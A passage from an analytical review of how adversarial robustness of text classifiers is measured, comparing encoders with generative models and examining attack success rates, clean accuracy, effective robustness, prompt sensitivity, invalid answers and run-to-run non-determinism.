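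The strongest model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, is a generative model trained to judge, when prompted, whether a description is relevant to a text. The general-purpose Qwen3-8B, of the same family and size, averages 66, so specialised training probably accounts for much of the reranker's lead. Piccolo and colleagues found an even larger effect in two 2-billion-parameter models built from the same base model. The one trained to choose between options beat the one trained to follow instructions in general by ten points.

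Size alone is a poor guide to accuracy in Aarab's results. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini average 43, below every encoder trained on NLI, while Qwen3-4B, with a similar number of parameters, reaches 65. A researcher who tested only the first two would have concluded that generative models in general were inaccurate. Wang and Lin's preliminary tests likewise relied on one Llama model and one Phi model.

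### When both kinds train on the labels

In *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review*, Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 25 models to classify sentences from research papers by their purpose, such as reporting a result, describing a limitation or pointing out a research gap. Each of 700 sentences has one of seven labels, and 140 of these sentences form the test set. The table leaves out four models that combine an encoder with a decoder.

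| Fine-tuned models | Number | Parameters | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 4 | up to 110 million | 88.6 | 92.8 (SciBERT) |
| Small generative models | 7 | 1 to 3.8 billion | 89.2 | 92.8 (Gemma2-2B) |
| Medium generative models | 6 | 7 to 8 billion | 92.2 | 93.6 (Nemotron-8B) |
| Large generative models | 4 | 9 to 14 billion, one undisclosed | 94.5 | 96.4 (GPT-4o-mini) |

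The best generative models scored highest, and each size group scored better on average than the next smaller one. Encoders scored about the same as generative models with at least nine times as many parameters. Claude 3 Sonnet, the best of 12 prompted models, scored 82.6 on the same sentences, lower than every fine-tuned encoder. Training on task labels made more difference here than the choice of architecture.

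The pretraining text mattered too. SciBERT has the same architecture and size as BERT but was pretrained on scientific papers. It scored 92.8 and BERT 86.1, a wider gap than the one between SciBERT and GPT-4o-mini. ConfliBERT, which was pretrained on texts about political conflict, beat a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters by almost seven points on the conflict records in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*

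Bolaños and colleagues tested the models on 140 sentences, so small differences in the results mean little. GPT-4o-mini made five errors, and SciBERT's score corresponds to about ten. The researchers also report only each model's best configuration. They tried most of the generative models in four configurations and the encoders in two, which gave the generative models more chances of a lucky result. The large models are plausibly more accurate, but the test set is too small to measure their advantage precisely.

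Another attempt at a fair comparison is *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), which adapts RoBERTa to categories that users define themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for the same task and limited its trainable weights to 126.8 million, about as many as the encoder's. The encoder was 4% to 15% less accurate than Llama. However, Llama also used its frozen weights in every prediction, so it was still a much larger model.

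### The same size, data and recipe

The model pairs built by Weller and colleagues come closest to isolating architecture. After pretraining on up to 2 trillion tokens of text, the two members of each pair competed at classification on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. After fine-tuning, the accuracies in percent were:

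| Parameters | Encoder | Generative model | Encoder's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 |

The encoder is more accurate than the generative model at every size, and the encoder with 400 million parameters even beats the generative model with 1 billion. That last comparison is uneven because Weller and colleagues ran short of computing time and trained the largest pair on only a third of the data. But the 150-million encoder also beats the 400-million generative model, and those two were trained on the same amount of text.

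This is the best evidence that generative models are less accurate at classification when everything else is equal. The difference is small compared with the effects of task labels, pretraining text or a wrong tokenizer setting in the other studies. It also comes from a single dataset, which may suit encoders particularly well.

The likely reason is that encoders use attention in both directions, which, according to *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), gives them richer information about the text. Suppose "A woman in a green coat is selling oranges" is followed by "The woman is dressed in green." An encoder can use the second sentence when computing the vectors for "green coat", while a generative model has to compute them without it. The words of the second sentence can still draw on the first, so the generative model has all the information it needs by the end, but it has had fewer opportunities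 to combine it. A generative model might be at less of a disadvantage on a single short phrase from a film review, but Weller and colleagues did not publish results for their generative models on such data.

The pretraining task may also matter, since the two models in each pair differ in that too. A generative model learns from predicting every token, whereas the encoders learned only from predicting hidden tokens, which made up 30% of the text for most of the training. This might favour the generative model when text is scarce. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that training first on next-token prediction and then on hidden tokens is an efficient way to build a model for tasks such as classification. Weller and colleagues got a different result when they trained their finished generative models on hidden tokens for another 50 billion tokens.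 The converted 400-million-parameter model scored 87.6% on MNLI, slightly less than before and well below the encoder trained on hidden tokens from the start. They suspect that the earlier study favoured next-token prediction because it used only 100 billion tokens of pretraining text.

An encoder with several billion parameters might beat generative models of the same size. Weller and colleagues think that a 3-billion-parameter encoder would probably outperform the generative models of 7 billion or more that lead rankings of text representations. But they note that large encoders are lacking and that their own go no higher than 1 billion. So in practice, a benchmark that accepts only encoders excludes nearly all larger models, including the ones that scored highest on the literature-review sentences.

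## How does clean accuracy affect a robustness score?

Wang and Lin worried that a model with low clean accuracy could still get misleadingly good robustness scores. Because of how the scores are calculated, this can happen with attack success rate but not with accuracy under attack.

### How the scores fit together

Suppose a model classifies C of N texts correctly and an attack turns S of those into errors. Texts that the model got wrong from the start still count as wrong, so accuracy under attack is (C − S) / N. This is the product of clean accuracy, C / N, and the share of correct answers that survive, (C − S) / C. Since the attack success rate is S / C, it follows that:

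accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Wang and Lin's figures for BERT on the film reviews in SST2 fit this identity. BERT had a clean accuracy of 91.54%, and TextFooler had a success rate of 92.80%. The product, 91.54 × (1 − 0.9280), rounds to 6.59, which matches the accuracy under attack in their table.

The performance drop rate adds no information to these scores. It equals 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy), and substituting the product above for accuracy under attack cancels clean accuracy and leaves only the attack success rate. Wang and Lin call the performance drop rate a normalised measure and average it over their two attacks. For BERT on SST2, this average is 81.06%, while the two attack success rates average 81.08%. The attack success rate already includes the division by clean accuracy, so the performance drop rate adds no correction for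 a weak baseline.

Both relative scores can therefore make a weak model look good. Suppose one model classifies 60% of texts correctly and another classifies 95% correctly. If an attack succeeds on 10% of the first model's correctly classified texts and 40% of the second's, the first model seems far more robust by attack success rate. But under attack it classifies 54% of all texts correctly, compared with 57% for the second.

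Wang and Lin's own results for CSQA, a five-option test of common sense, show a small reversal of this kind. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 1,221. Without a defence, RoBERTa answered 731 correctly, and TextFooler made 142 of those answers wrong (19.4%), leaving 589. With the defence Flooding-X, it answered 716 correctly and lost 137 (19.1%), leaving 579. The defended model therefore did slightly better on attack success rate but worse on accuracy under attack, with ten fewer correct answers, though both differences are too small to matter in themselves.

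A model's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its clean accuracy, because the model can only keep correct answers it already had. Llama3-8B had a clean accuracy of 76.9% at recognising paraphrases in MRPC, so its accuracy under attack could have been at most 76.9%, even if every attack had failed. Accuracy under attack is a share of all pairs, including those the model got wrong before the attack, so a score of 50% would have meant that it still classified half of the full set correctly.

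A high accuracy under attack can still belong to a useless classifier. The program that labels every review positive is right about half the time on SST2, with or without an attack, which is far better than any undefended encoder manages under TextFooler. The 50% is a true description of how the program performs under attack, but few people would choose it over BERT. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, explain why clean accuracy belongs next to the robustness score: if attacks are rare and errors on attacked inputs are cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. One can put numbers on this. If attackers alter a share q of the texts, the overall accuracy is:

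(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack

By this formula, BERT, with 91.5% accuracy on clean texts and 6.6% on attacked texts, is more accurate overall than the constant program if attackers alter fewer than 49% of the texts.

The identity can fail for a fixed adversarial set, a stored collection of altered texts reused on new models. Researchers usually test a model on the whole collection, including texts whose originals it misclassified, and an alteration can correct an error. Suppose a model with a clean accuracy of 60% loses 30% of its correct answers, but the alterations also fix 10% of its errors. Its accuracy on the altered texts is 42% + 4% = 46%, and its performance drop rate is 23%, below the attack success rate of 30%. For a model with a clean accuracy of 95% and the same two rates, the performance drop rate is 29.5%, which is worse only because the model had fewer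 errors to fix.

### A worked example with 1,000 texts

In a hypothetical example, an encoder and a generative model face the same attack on the same 1,000 texts. Before the attack, the encoder classifies 950 texts correctly and the generative model 770. After the attack, each still classifies 400 correctly. The common-correct set, meaning the test items that all compared models classify correctly before any attack, contains 750 texts. Of these, the encoder still classifies 380 correctly after the attack and the generative model 392.

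| Score | Encoder | Generative model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.0% | 77.0% | 18.0 |
| Accuracy under attack | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| Successful attacks as a share of all 1,000 texts | 55.0% | 37.0% | 18.0 |
| Attack success rate (share of originally correct texts) | 57.9% | 48.1% | 9.8 |
| Attack success rate on the common-correct set | 49.3% | 47.7% | 1.6 |

The models are almost equally robust on the 750 shared texts. The usual attack success rate alone would make the generative model look clearly more robust, but more than eight points of the 9.8-point gap come from the choice of texts.

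The encoder alone correctly classified another 200 texts, and the attack changed 180 of those answers (90%). Including these texts raises the encoder's overall attack success rate from 49.3% to 57.9%. They don't count toward the generative model's rate because it misclassified them before the attack. The generative model was right and the encoder wrong on only 20 texts. The attack changed 12 of those answers, too few to affect the generative model's rate much.

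This selection effect arises if texts that are hard to classify are also easy to attack, which is plausible. A lukewarm review may get a probability of 55% for the correct label, so that changing one word is enough to flip the prediction, while a rave review leaves a wide margin. The more accurate model classifies more of the lukewarm reviews correctly, so it has more correct answers that are easy to flip. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the general point, for attacks that try to get harmful answers out of chatbots, that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities.

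Low clean accuracy can also push the attack success rate up. If a model reliably classifies 54% of the texts in a two-class task and picks a label at random for the rest, it gets 77% right on average. In that case, 230 of the generative model's 770 correct answers would be right by chance, and an attack could probably overturn many of them with little effort. Which effect is stronger depends on the models and the dataset, so a weak model's attack success rate is hard to interpret. It can make the model look either more or less robust than it is.

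### Which texts should count?

Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count an altered input as an adversarial example only if the model classified the original correctly, while others accept any change in the model's answer.

There is a good argument for the stricter rule of counting only texts that a model classified correctly before the attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, apply this rule to generative models of many sizes, most of them fitted with a classification head. They argue that otherwise an error on an attacked text could reflect either a lack of robustness or a lack of ability. For example, if a model labels a positive review negative both before and after someone adds a typo, the second error does not show whether the model is robust to typos. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst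 Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, use the same denominator and observe that an attacker cannot fool a model on a text that it already gets wrong.

The drawback of the rule is that each model gets its own set of texts. This hardly matters if the models are about equally accurate. On Howe and colleagues' spam task, the smallest and largest Pythia models had clean accuracies of at least 98% and 99%, so both were attacked on nearly the same emails. On film reviews, their accuracies were 86% and 95.5%, so up to about one review in seven could count for the large model but not for the small one, which could create a selection effect.

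A common-correct set keeps the benefit of the rule and removes this cost, since all models face the same texts and all of them start at 100%. It has limits of its own, though:

- It leaves out real failures. In the worked example, the encoder lost 180 correct answers that the comparison on 750 texts ignores. A platform that filters posts would have to deal with them.
- It hides the difference in ability. The encoder's lead of 18 points in clean accuracy disappears from the score.
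- It favours easy texts, because the weakest model in the comparison largely decides which texts remain.
- It changes with the list of models. If ten models were each 90% accurate and made their errors independently, only 35% of the texts would be left. If they all made the same errors, 90% would be left. Adding an eleventh model could change the scores of the other ten, and results from two papers would not be comparable.

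Models compared only on texts they all classify correctly can still differ in confidence. For the same text, one model may give the correct label a probability of 99% and another 51%. That difference arguably belongs in a measure of robustness, but the shared texts can also include some that a model classified correctly by chance.

For these reasons, a common-correct set works best as a check on whether a difference in attack success rates in the main result remains when the models are compared on the same texts. In the worked example, the remaining difference of 1.6 points is 12 texts, which could easily be due to chance.

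Research on image classifiers offers a simpler convention for reporting the main result. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tests more than 50 models and reports each model's clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, in most cases on the whole test set. An image counts as misclassified under attack if any of four attacks succeeds. Using the whole test set gives every model the same denominator, and readers can calculate the attack success rate from the two accuracies.

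Another option is to require a minimum clean accuracy. Gupta and colleagues set the minimum at 85% for their tests on challenge sets, which are collections of texts written to expose weaknesses. They reason that models above this level are candidates for real use and therefore need stress-testing. Under this rule, Wang and Lin's benchmark would have included Llama3-8B (89.5%) and Phi3-3.8B (85.9%) for SST2, but excluded BERT for MRPC (84.4%) and RoBERTa for both common-sense tests.

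Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and Gupta and colleagues made an exception to theirs. They trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on a higher-quality dataset of sentence pairs, and analysed it even though its clean accuracy was only 78.3%. It was more robust on several challenge sets than models trained on older data, which was one of their more encouraging results and one that a strict threshold would have excluded.

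### An unclear denominator and some rates of 0%

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that attacks on BERT nearly always succeeded, while attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5 never did. Flan-T5 is a 250-million-parameter encoder-decoder model that writes its answers as text. The models' clean accuracies and the denominators of the attack success rates make this gap almost impossible to interpret.

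Their paper defines the attack success rate in two ways. The first formula divides the number of successful attacks by the number of test texts. A later definition and the algorithm divide by the number of texts that the model originally classified correctly. The reported BERT result uses the second definition. Out of 100 texts, TextFooler succeeded on 45 and failed on 3, and the program skipped the 52 that BERT had already misclassified. Accuracy fell from 48% to 3%, and the reported success rate of 93.75% is 45 / 48. The first formula would have given 45%.

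Dividing the number of successful attacks by all texts would make models with low clean accuracy look even more robust than the usual attack success rate does. An attack on BERT could then never have scored above 48%, because there were only 48 correct answers to overturn. In the worked example with 1,000 texts, dividing by all texts widens the generative model's apparent lead from 9.8 points to 18.

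BERT's clean accuracy of 48% is a bigger problem, because the dataset, SST-2, has two classes and random guessing would do as well. Wang and Lin's fine-tuned BERT reached 91.5% on similar film reviews. A likely explanation is that the classification head in the later study had not learned the task, in which case TextFooler mostly overturned guesses that happened to be correct. Yet the attack success rate in that study was 93.75%, almost the same as the 92.80% that Wang and Lin measured on a working BERT model. This relative score therefore does not distinguish a competent classifier that fails under attack from one that never worked.

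The rates of 0% are even less informative. For RoBERTa, Gidatkar and colleagues ran BERTAttack, a program that uses BERT to suggest replacement words, on 20 texts. RoBERTa had already misclassified 13 of them, so only 7 were attacked, and all 7 attacks failed. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail seven times in a row in about 8% of such experiments. RoBERTa's clean accuracy is also uncertain, because one table gives it as 35% and another as 20%. The results for RoBERTa and BERT are not directly comparable either, because, according to the description of the set-up, RoBERTa answered questions from SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension dataset, while BERT classified film reviews.

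A success rate of 0% can mean that a model is robust, but it can also mean that the model gives the same answer whatever the input, like the program that labels every review positive. When clean accuracy is 20% or 35%, this is worth checking, for instance by counting how often the model gives each answer. The attack may also be broken or receive no usable signal from the model. To test for this, Carlini and colleagues recommend allowing the attack to make larger and larger changes. With no limit on the changes, any attack should eventually succeed every time, if only by turning the text into a real example of another class, so an attack that still fails has been applied incorrectly.

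Gidatkar and colleagues do not describe such a test, and they interpret RoBERTa's result as complete resilience. That is hard to believe as a general claim about the model, because in Wang and Lin's experiments, which used a different attack and different data, TextFooler overturned 92% of their RoBERTa's correct answers on SST2.

### Effective robustness

Some researchers try to correct for clean accuracy by comparing a model's robustness with that of other models that have the same clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced this idea, called effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on photographs that other researchers had gathered separately.

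Taori and colleagues compare two models in their motivating example. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues want to call the first model more robust, and they regard standard accuracy as a confounder that has to be removed.

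To do this, they plotted both accuracies for 78 ordinary models and drew a line through the points. The line predicts how accurate a model should be on the new test given its standard accuracy. The score is the distance from it:

effective robustness = actual accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

The relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy on a new test set is linear only after a logit transformation, which replaces each accuracy x with ln(x / (1 − x)) and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The linear fit was almost perfect for one new test set, ImageNetV2. A typical model has a robustness score of about zero, and a positive score means that a model does better on the new test set than its standard accuracy would suggest.

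Taori and colleagues warn that effective robustness is not enough on its own, because a training method could raise it while lowering accuracy on both tests. They therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much the method changes accuracy on the new test. For example, on a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but among models of one common type, that training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

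*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) later found a flaw that matters for comparing prompted models with fine-tuned encoders. The paper compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. A model does worse on a standard test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a lower accuracy for it on the new test, and the model can exceed that prediction more easily.

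One remedy is to predict accuracy from two standard tests at once, one for each kind of training data. This removed most of the apparent advantage. On one set of small photographs, the effective robustness of ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6.

The same bias would favour a prompted Llama over a fine-tuned BERT. Only BERT was trained on SST2's labels, so Llama's clean accuracy on SST2 would understate its ability and inflate its effective robustness. Shi and colleagues' remedy is hard to apply because there is no obvious second test that matches the training of a general-purpose language model.

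Researchers have measured effective robustness on text, but for natural differences between datasets rather than adversarial attacks. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models, with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as the standard test and 15 other datasets as the new ones. Encoders and generative models fine-tuned in the same way were equally robust. Prompted models did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the prompted models had little or no training on SQuAD, so this advantage may partly reflect the bias that Shi and colleagues described in 2023. The best fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model prompted with examples, but about the same on the other datasets.

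Awadalla and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial changes, and no published study seems to measure effective robustness against attacks on text. Such a study would first have to show that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under attack. In Wang and Lin's results for undefended encoders, the models rank in the same order on both scores for the film reviews in MR, but not for MRPC. On MR, clean accuracies of 85.6%, 87.2%, 88.7% and 90.7% correspond to accuracies of 3.9%, 5.2%, 6.8% and 9.9% under TextFooler. On MRPC, DeBERTa has the highest clean accuracy (87.9%) but only 3.0% under attack, while RoBERTa has 87.0% clean accuracy and 6.1% under attack.

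Adversarial selection can also make the relationship between clean and adversarial accuracy nonlinear. Taori and colleagues included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with clean accuracy. A fixed adversarial set made against BERT could produce a similar pattern.

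Without a reliable line, effective robustness depends on the slope chosen. In the worked example, suppose the encoder, which falls from 95% to 40%, lies exactly on the line. For a model with 77% clean accuracy, the predicted accuracy under attack is then about 11% with a slope of 1 on the logit scale and about 22% with a slope of 0.5. The generative model's actual accuracy under attack is 40%, the same as the encoder's, so its effective robustness is 29 points with the first slope and 18 with the second. Four encoders whose clean accuracies lie within about five points of each other are not enough to determine the right slope at 77%.

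## How much do prompts and answer formats change the result?

Clean accuracy and attack success rate both assume that a model gives each text one label. With a prompted model, that label depends on the instruction, the label words, any examples and their order, and the method of reading the output, so Wang and Lin doubt that the score measures the model itself. Recent studies have measured how much each choice matters, though mostly on unattacked text.

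### The instruction and the examples

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions for each dataset. One minimal prompt for film reviews gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was", and the model finishes the sentence. The full instructions ask for the sentiment and name the two permitted labels.

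Given minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B assigned the label words probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹, so the predicted label depended on which of two very unlikely words was slightly more likely. On multiple-choice tests, including the CSQA questions in Wang and Lin's benchmark, scores varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts but only 2% to 3% across the full instructions. Full instructions often helped on ordinary classification too, but minimal prompts did better on AG News. Most of the remaining variation disappeared when Pecher and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions and added two labelled examples per class. Much of the sensitivity in this literature therefore comes from prompts that few people would choose for a real classifier.

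*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that prompt templates influence a model's token scores more than the questions do. However, a template can raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" together without changing which is higher. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), where models rated texts for sentiment and toxicity, switching the prompting strategy changed the correlation with human ratings by less than 0.01 on average.

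The order of the examples in a few-shot prompt can also change accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, on 15 models, most of them small. On AG News, reordering the same examples produced a standard deviation of 2.7 points in accuracy, about the same as replacing them with different ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten orders will beat the worst by about eight points on average. That gap is larger than the five points by which GPT-4o with examples trailed the best encoder on AG News in Valdes Gonzalez's experiments.

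A researcher can reduce this problem by using separate labelled data to choose the order of the examples, much as Wang and Lin chose a learning rate for each encoder. In Li and colleagues' classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to get over 98% of the accuracy of the best order. Using more examples also makes order matter less for classification, according to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026).

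### Reading a label from the output

Scoring the label tokens and parsing the written answer can both miss a correct answer.

Scoring label tokens works best if each label is a single token. Qwen3.5 splits "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so a program that looks for the whole word in the first token will not find it. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), one model answered "ancient" to all 200 queries, but a first-token parser recorded a parsing error because the word had been split in two. Matching the full text fixed this.

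A space before the answer can change the result. Many tokenizers have one token for "3" and another for "3" with a space in front. When Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, asked Llama 3.1 to rate how similar the words "train" and "underground" are, the rating depended on which kind of token they allowed. Across four benchmarks, using the tokens with a space improved performance by 5% to 10%, although it made little difference for the Phi models.

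The problem is larger when the model would not have started its answer with a label. A model about to write "My answer is C" starts with "My", so the scores of the option letters at that point may not reflect its choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores often don't match the answers that instruction-tuned models write, especially on sensitive topics where the model may refuse.

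Prompt templates and scoring methods can distort comparisons between models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored the options by probability. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

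Pecher and colleagues searched the models' written answers for label words and accepted an answer only if it contained exactly one label. With full instructions, this rule gave lower accuracy than label-token scoring. A judge model would accept more phrasings, but in a robustness test the altered text might mislead the judge as well as the model being tested.

The program can also block every token that does not fit a permitted answer. In the earlier film review example, this raises the probability of the correct label from 60% to 75%. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of blocking on mathematics and letter puzzles. They attribute most of the harm that earlier work reported from it to differences in prompts and output formats. When they held both constant, blocking invalid answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

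An encoder with a classification head can only output one of a fixed set of labels. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in a footnote to *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* that generative models might be at a disadvantage against DeBERTa because their output was left unrestricted.

### Invalid answers

If the answer format is not restricted, some answers will contain no label, two labels or a refusal. Suppose a prompted model classifies 1,000 texts and gets 800 right and 100 wrong, with 100 invalid answers. An attacker then alters the 800 correctly classified texts. The model still classifies 560 of them correctly, but it gives the wrong label for 120 and an invalid answer for the other 120.

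| Treatment of invalid answers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 80.0% | 56.0% | 30.0% |
| Drop them before and after the attack | 88.9% | 71.8% | 17.6% |
| Drop them before the attack, count them as errors after it | 88.9% | 62.2% | 30.0% |

Dropping all invalid answers makes the model look more accurate and more robust. The attack success rate falls to 120/680 because the calculation leaves out the 120 texts on which the attack kept the model from giving a valid answer. Accuracy under attack also no longer equals clean accuracy times the share of correct answers that survive the attack, because the two accuracies now refer to different sets of texts.

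Measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether invalid answers count as errors. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, one model gave invalid answers to between 37% and 80% of queries, depending on the test condition, but was 90% to 100% accurate on the rest. Counting the invalid answers as errors would put its accuracy between 18% and 63%.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts invalid answers as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. This is a sensible default for a robustness benchmark, since otherwise an attacker who provokes a refusal would improve the model's score. But the effect of an invalid answer in practice depends on the system around the model. If a spam filter lets through every email without a valid label, the spammer succeeds by provoking a refusal. If it sends such emails to a human moderator, the attack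 only takes up the moderator's time. A benchmark should therefore also report the number of invalid answers before and after the attack.

Proboszcz and Cichosz recorded unusable answers as "no". Assigning a default label in this way affects results unevenly, because an attack that makes the model refuse counts as a success if the correct label is "yes" and as a failure if the correct label is "no".

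### Different answers to the same text

Prompted models sometimes change their answers even without an attack. Researchers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at this setting and found that accuracy differed by up to 15% between identical runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used models to judge answers to 29 questions and found flip rates at temperature 0 of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that users cannot set the temperature of GPT-5.

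One cause is rounding. A provider processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Each order rounds slightly differently, which can change the model's choice when two answers are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that raising the batch size from 1 to 32 on a small Qwen model changed 62 of 32,640 token choices (0.19%), all of them near ties.

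Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, published in October, studied the problem in classifiers. They trained 180 small models from scratch and changed only the conditions under which the finished models ran. Moving a model from a graphics card to an ordinary processor with less precise numbers changed these shares of labels:

| Classifier | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| BERT with a classification head | 0.3% |
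| Models that predict the label as a token | about 2% |
| GPT-2 that scores the text under each label | 5.6% |

The last type, a generative classifier in the statistical sense, was the most fragile because small errors add up over every word of the text. In the worst case, 39% of its labels changed. Prompted models are most similar to the type in the middle row, but Kasa, Kasa and Negi did not test any.

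Padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to the same length, had an even larger effect. Changing the amount of padding altered about a fifth of the GPT-2 models' labels and none of BERT's. The GPT-2 models had the padding on the left, so changing it gave every word a new position number. This seems to be a problem of older designs, because a Qwen3 model that also had padding on the left but encoded positions differently changed no labels.

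Repeating a text under identical conditions always gave identical scores. Atil and colleagues also got repeatable results from Llama-3-8B when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations. Researchers can therefore remove most of this variation by running a model themselves, which users of a hosted model cannot do.

### Separating random changes from successful attacks

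Random variation between runs is a particular problem for robustness tests because attacks move texts towards the point where two labels are tied. In Przybyła and colleagues' propaganda example, the attack stopped when the classifier only just favoured the wrong label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities hardly vary between runs when they are close to 0 or 1, but vary significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8.

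An attack queries the model many times, so a random error can make it appear to succeed. TextFooler needed about 97 queries per text against DeBERTa in Wang and Lin's benchmark. If a prompted model had a 1% chance of a random error at each call, 97 independent calls would produce at least one error 62% of the time, even if none of the rewordings had any effect. A program that stops at the first wrong answer would count each of these cases as a successful attack.

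Researchers can control for label changes that the attack did not cause by running the clean texts repeatedly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* calls a repeated run with nothing changed an identity control, and its control produced no changes. If an attack submits one altered version of each text, a second clean run shows how many labels would have changed anyway. If an attack makes 97 queries per text, a fair control is to submit the original text 97 times and record whether any answer is wrong. Researchers should then submit each successful adversarial text several more times and count it only if the model usually gets it wrong.

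A statistical test can help when answers vary a lot. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code generation, compared results for each altered prompt with pooled results from the originals and corrected for the many comparisons.

### Models that change under the same name

Hosted models also change when their developers release new versions. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Robustness Over Time*, and later added GPT-4o. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on SST-2 when the prompt contained no examples.

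| GPT-3.5 version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with altered instructions | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

The November version scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so an inability to classify sentiment cannot explain the result. Liu and colleagues found that this version often did not follow the required answer format. Its performance drop rate of 80% may therefore reflect invalid answers more than changes in how it classified the reviews. The attack in this table changed only the instruction, which someone submitting a review to a website normally cannot do. A fine-tuned encoder has no instruction to change.

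Liu and colleagues repeated their tests every week from January 2024. In mid-February, GPT-3.5's clean accuracy fell on three of five tasks and rose on another. According to OpenAI's release notes, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from the June version to the January one on 16 February. A researcher who measured clean accuracy before that date and ran the attack after it would have compared two different models. GPT-4 barely changed over the same period.

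### Prompts and random seeds

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by fixing their choices in advance. They can write several full prompts before seeing any test results, run the attack with each one, and report the average and the spread. They can prevent invalid answers by scoring only the permitted labels, provided they check on a sample that this agrees with the model's written answers. For a hosted model, they can request a dated version and run the clean and attacked texts close together. Downloaded weights are safer, because a provider cannot change or withdraw them.

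A generative model with a classification head needs no prompt or answer parsing, but results for such a fine-tuned classifier may not carry over to the prompted models that many people use. Fine-tuning also makes results vary, as it does for encoders. The random seed sets the head's initial weights and the order of the training texts, so two models trained on the same data can disagree on some texts. Settings such as the learning rate matter too, and training can fail outright, as it probably did for the BERT model that scored 48% in Gidatkar and colleagues' study.

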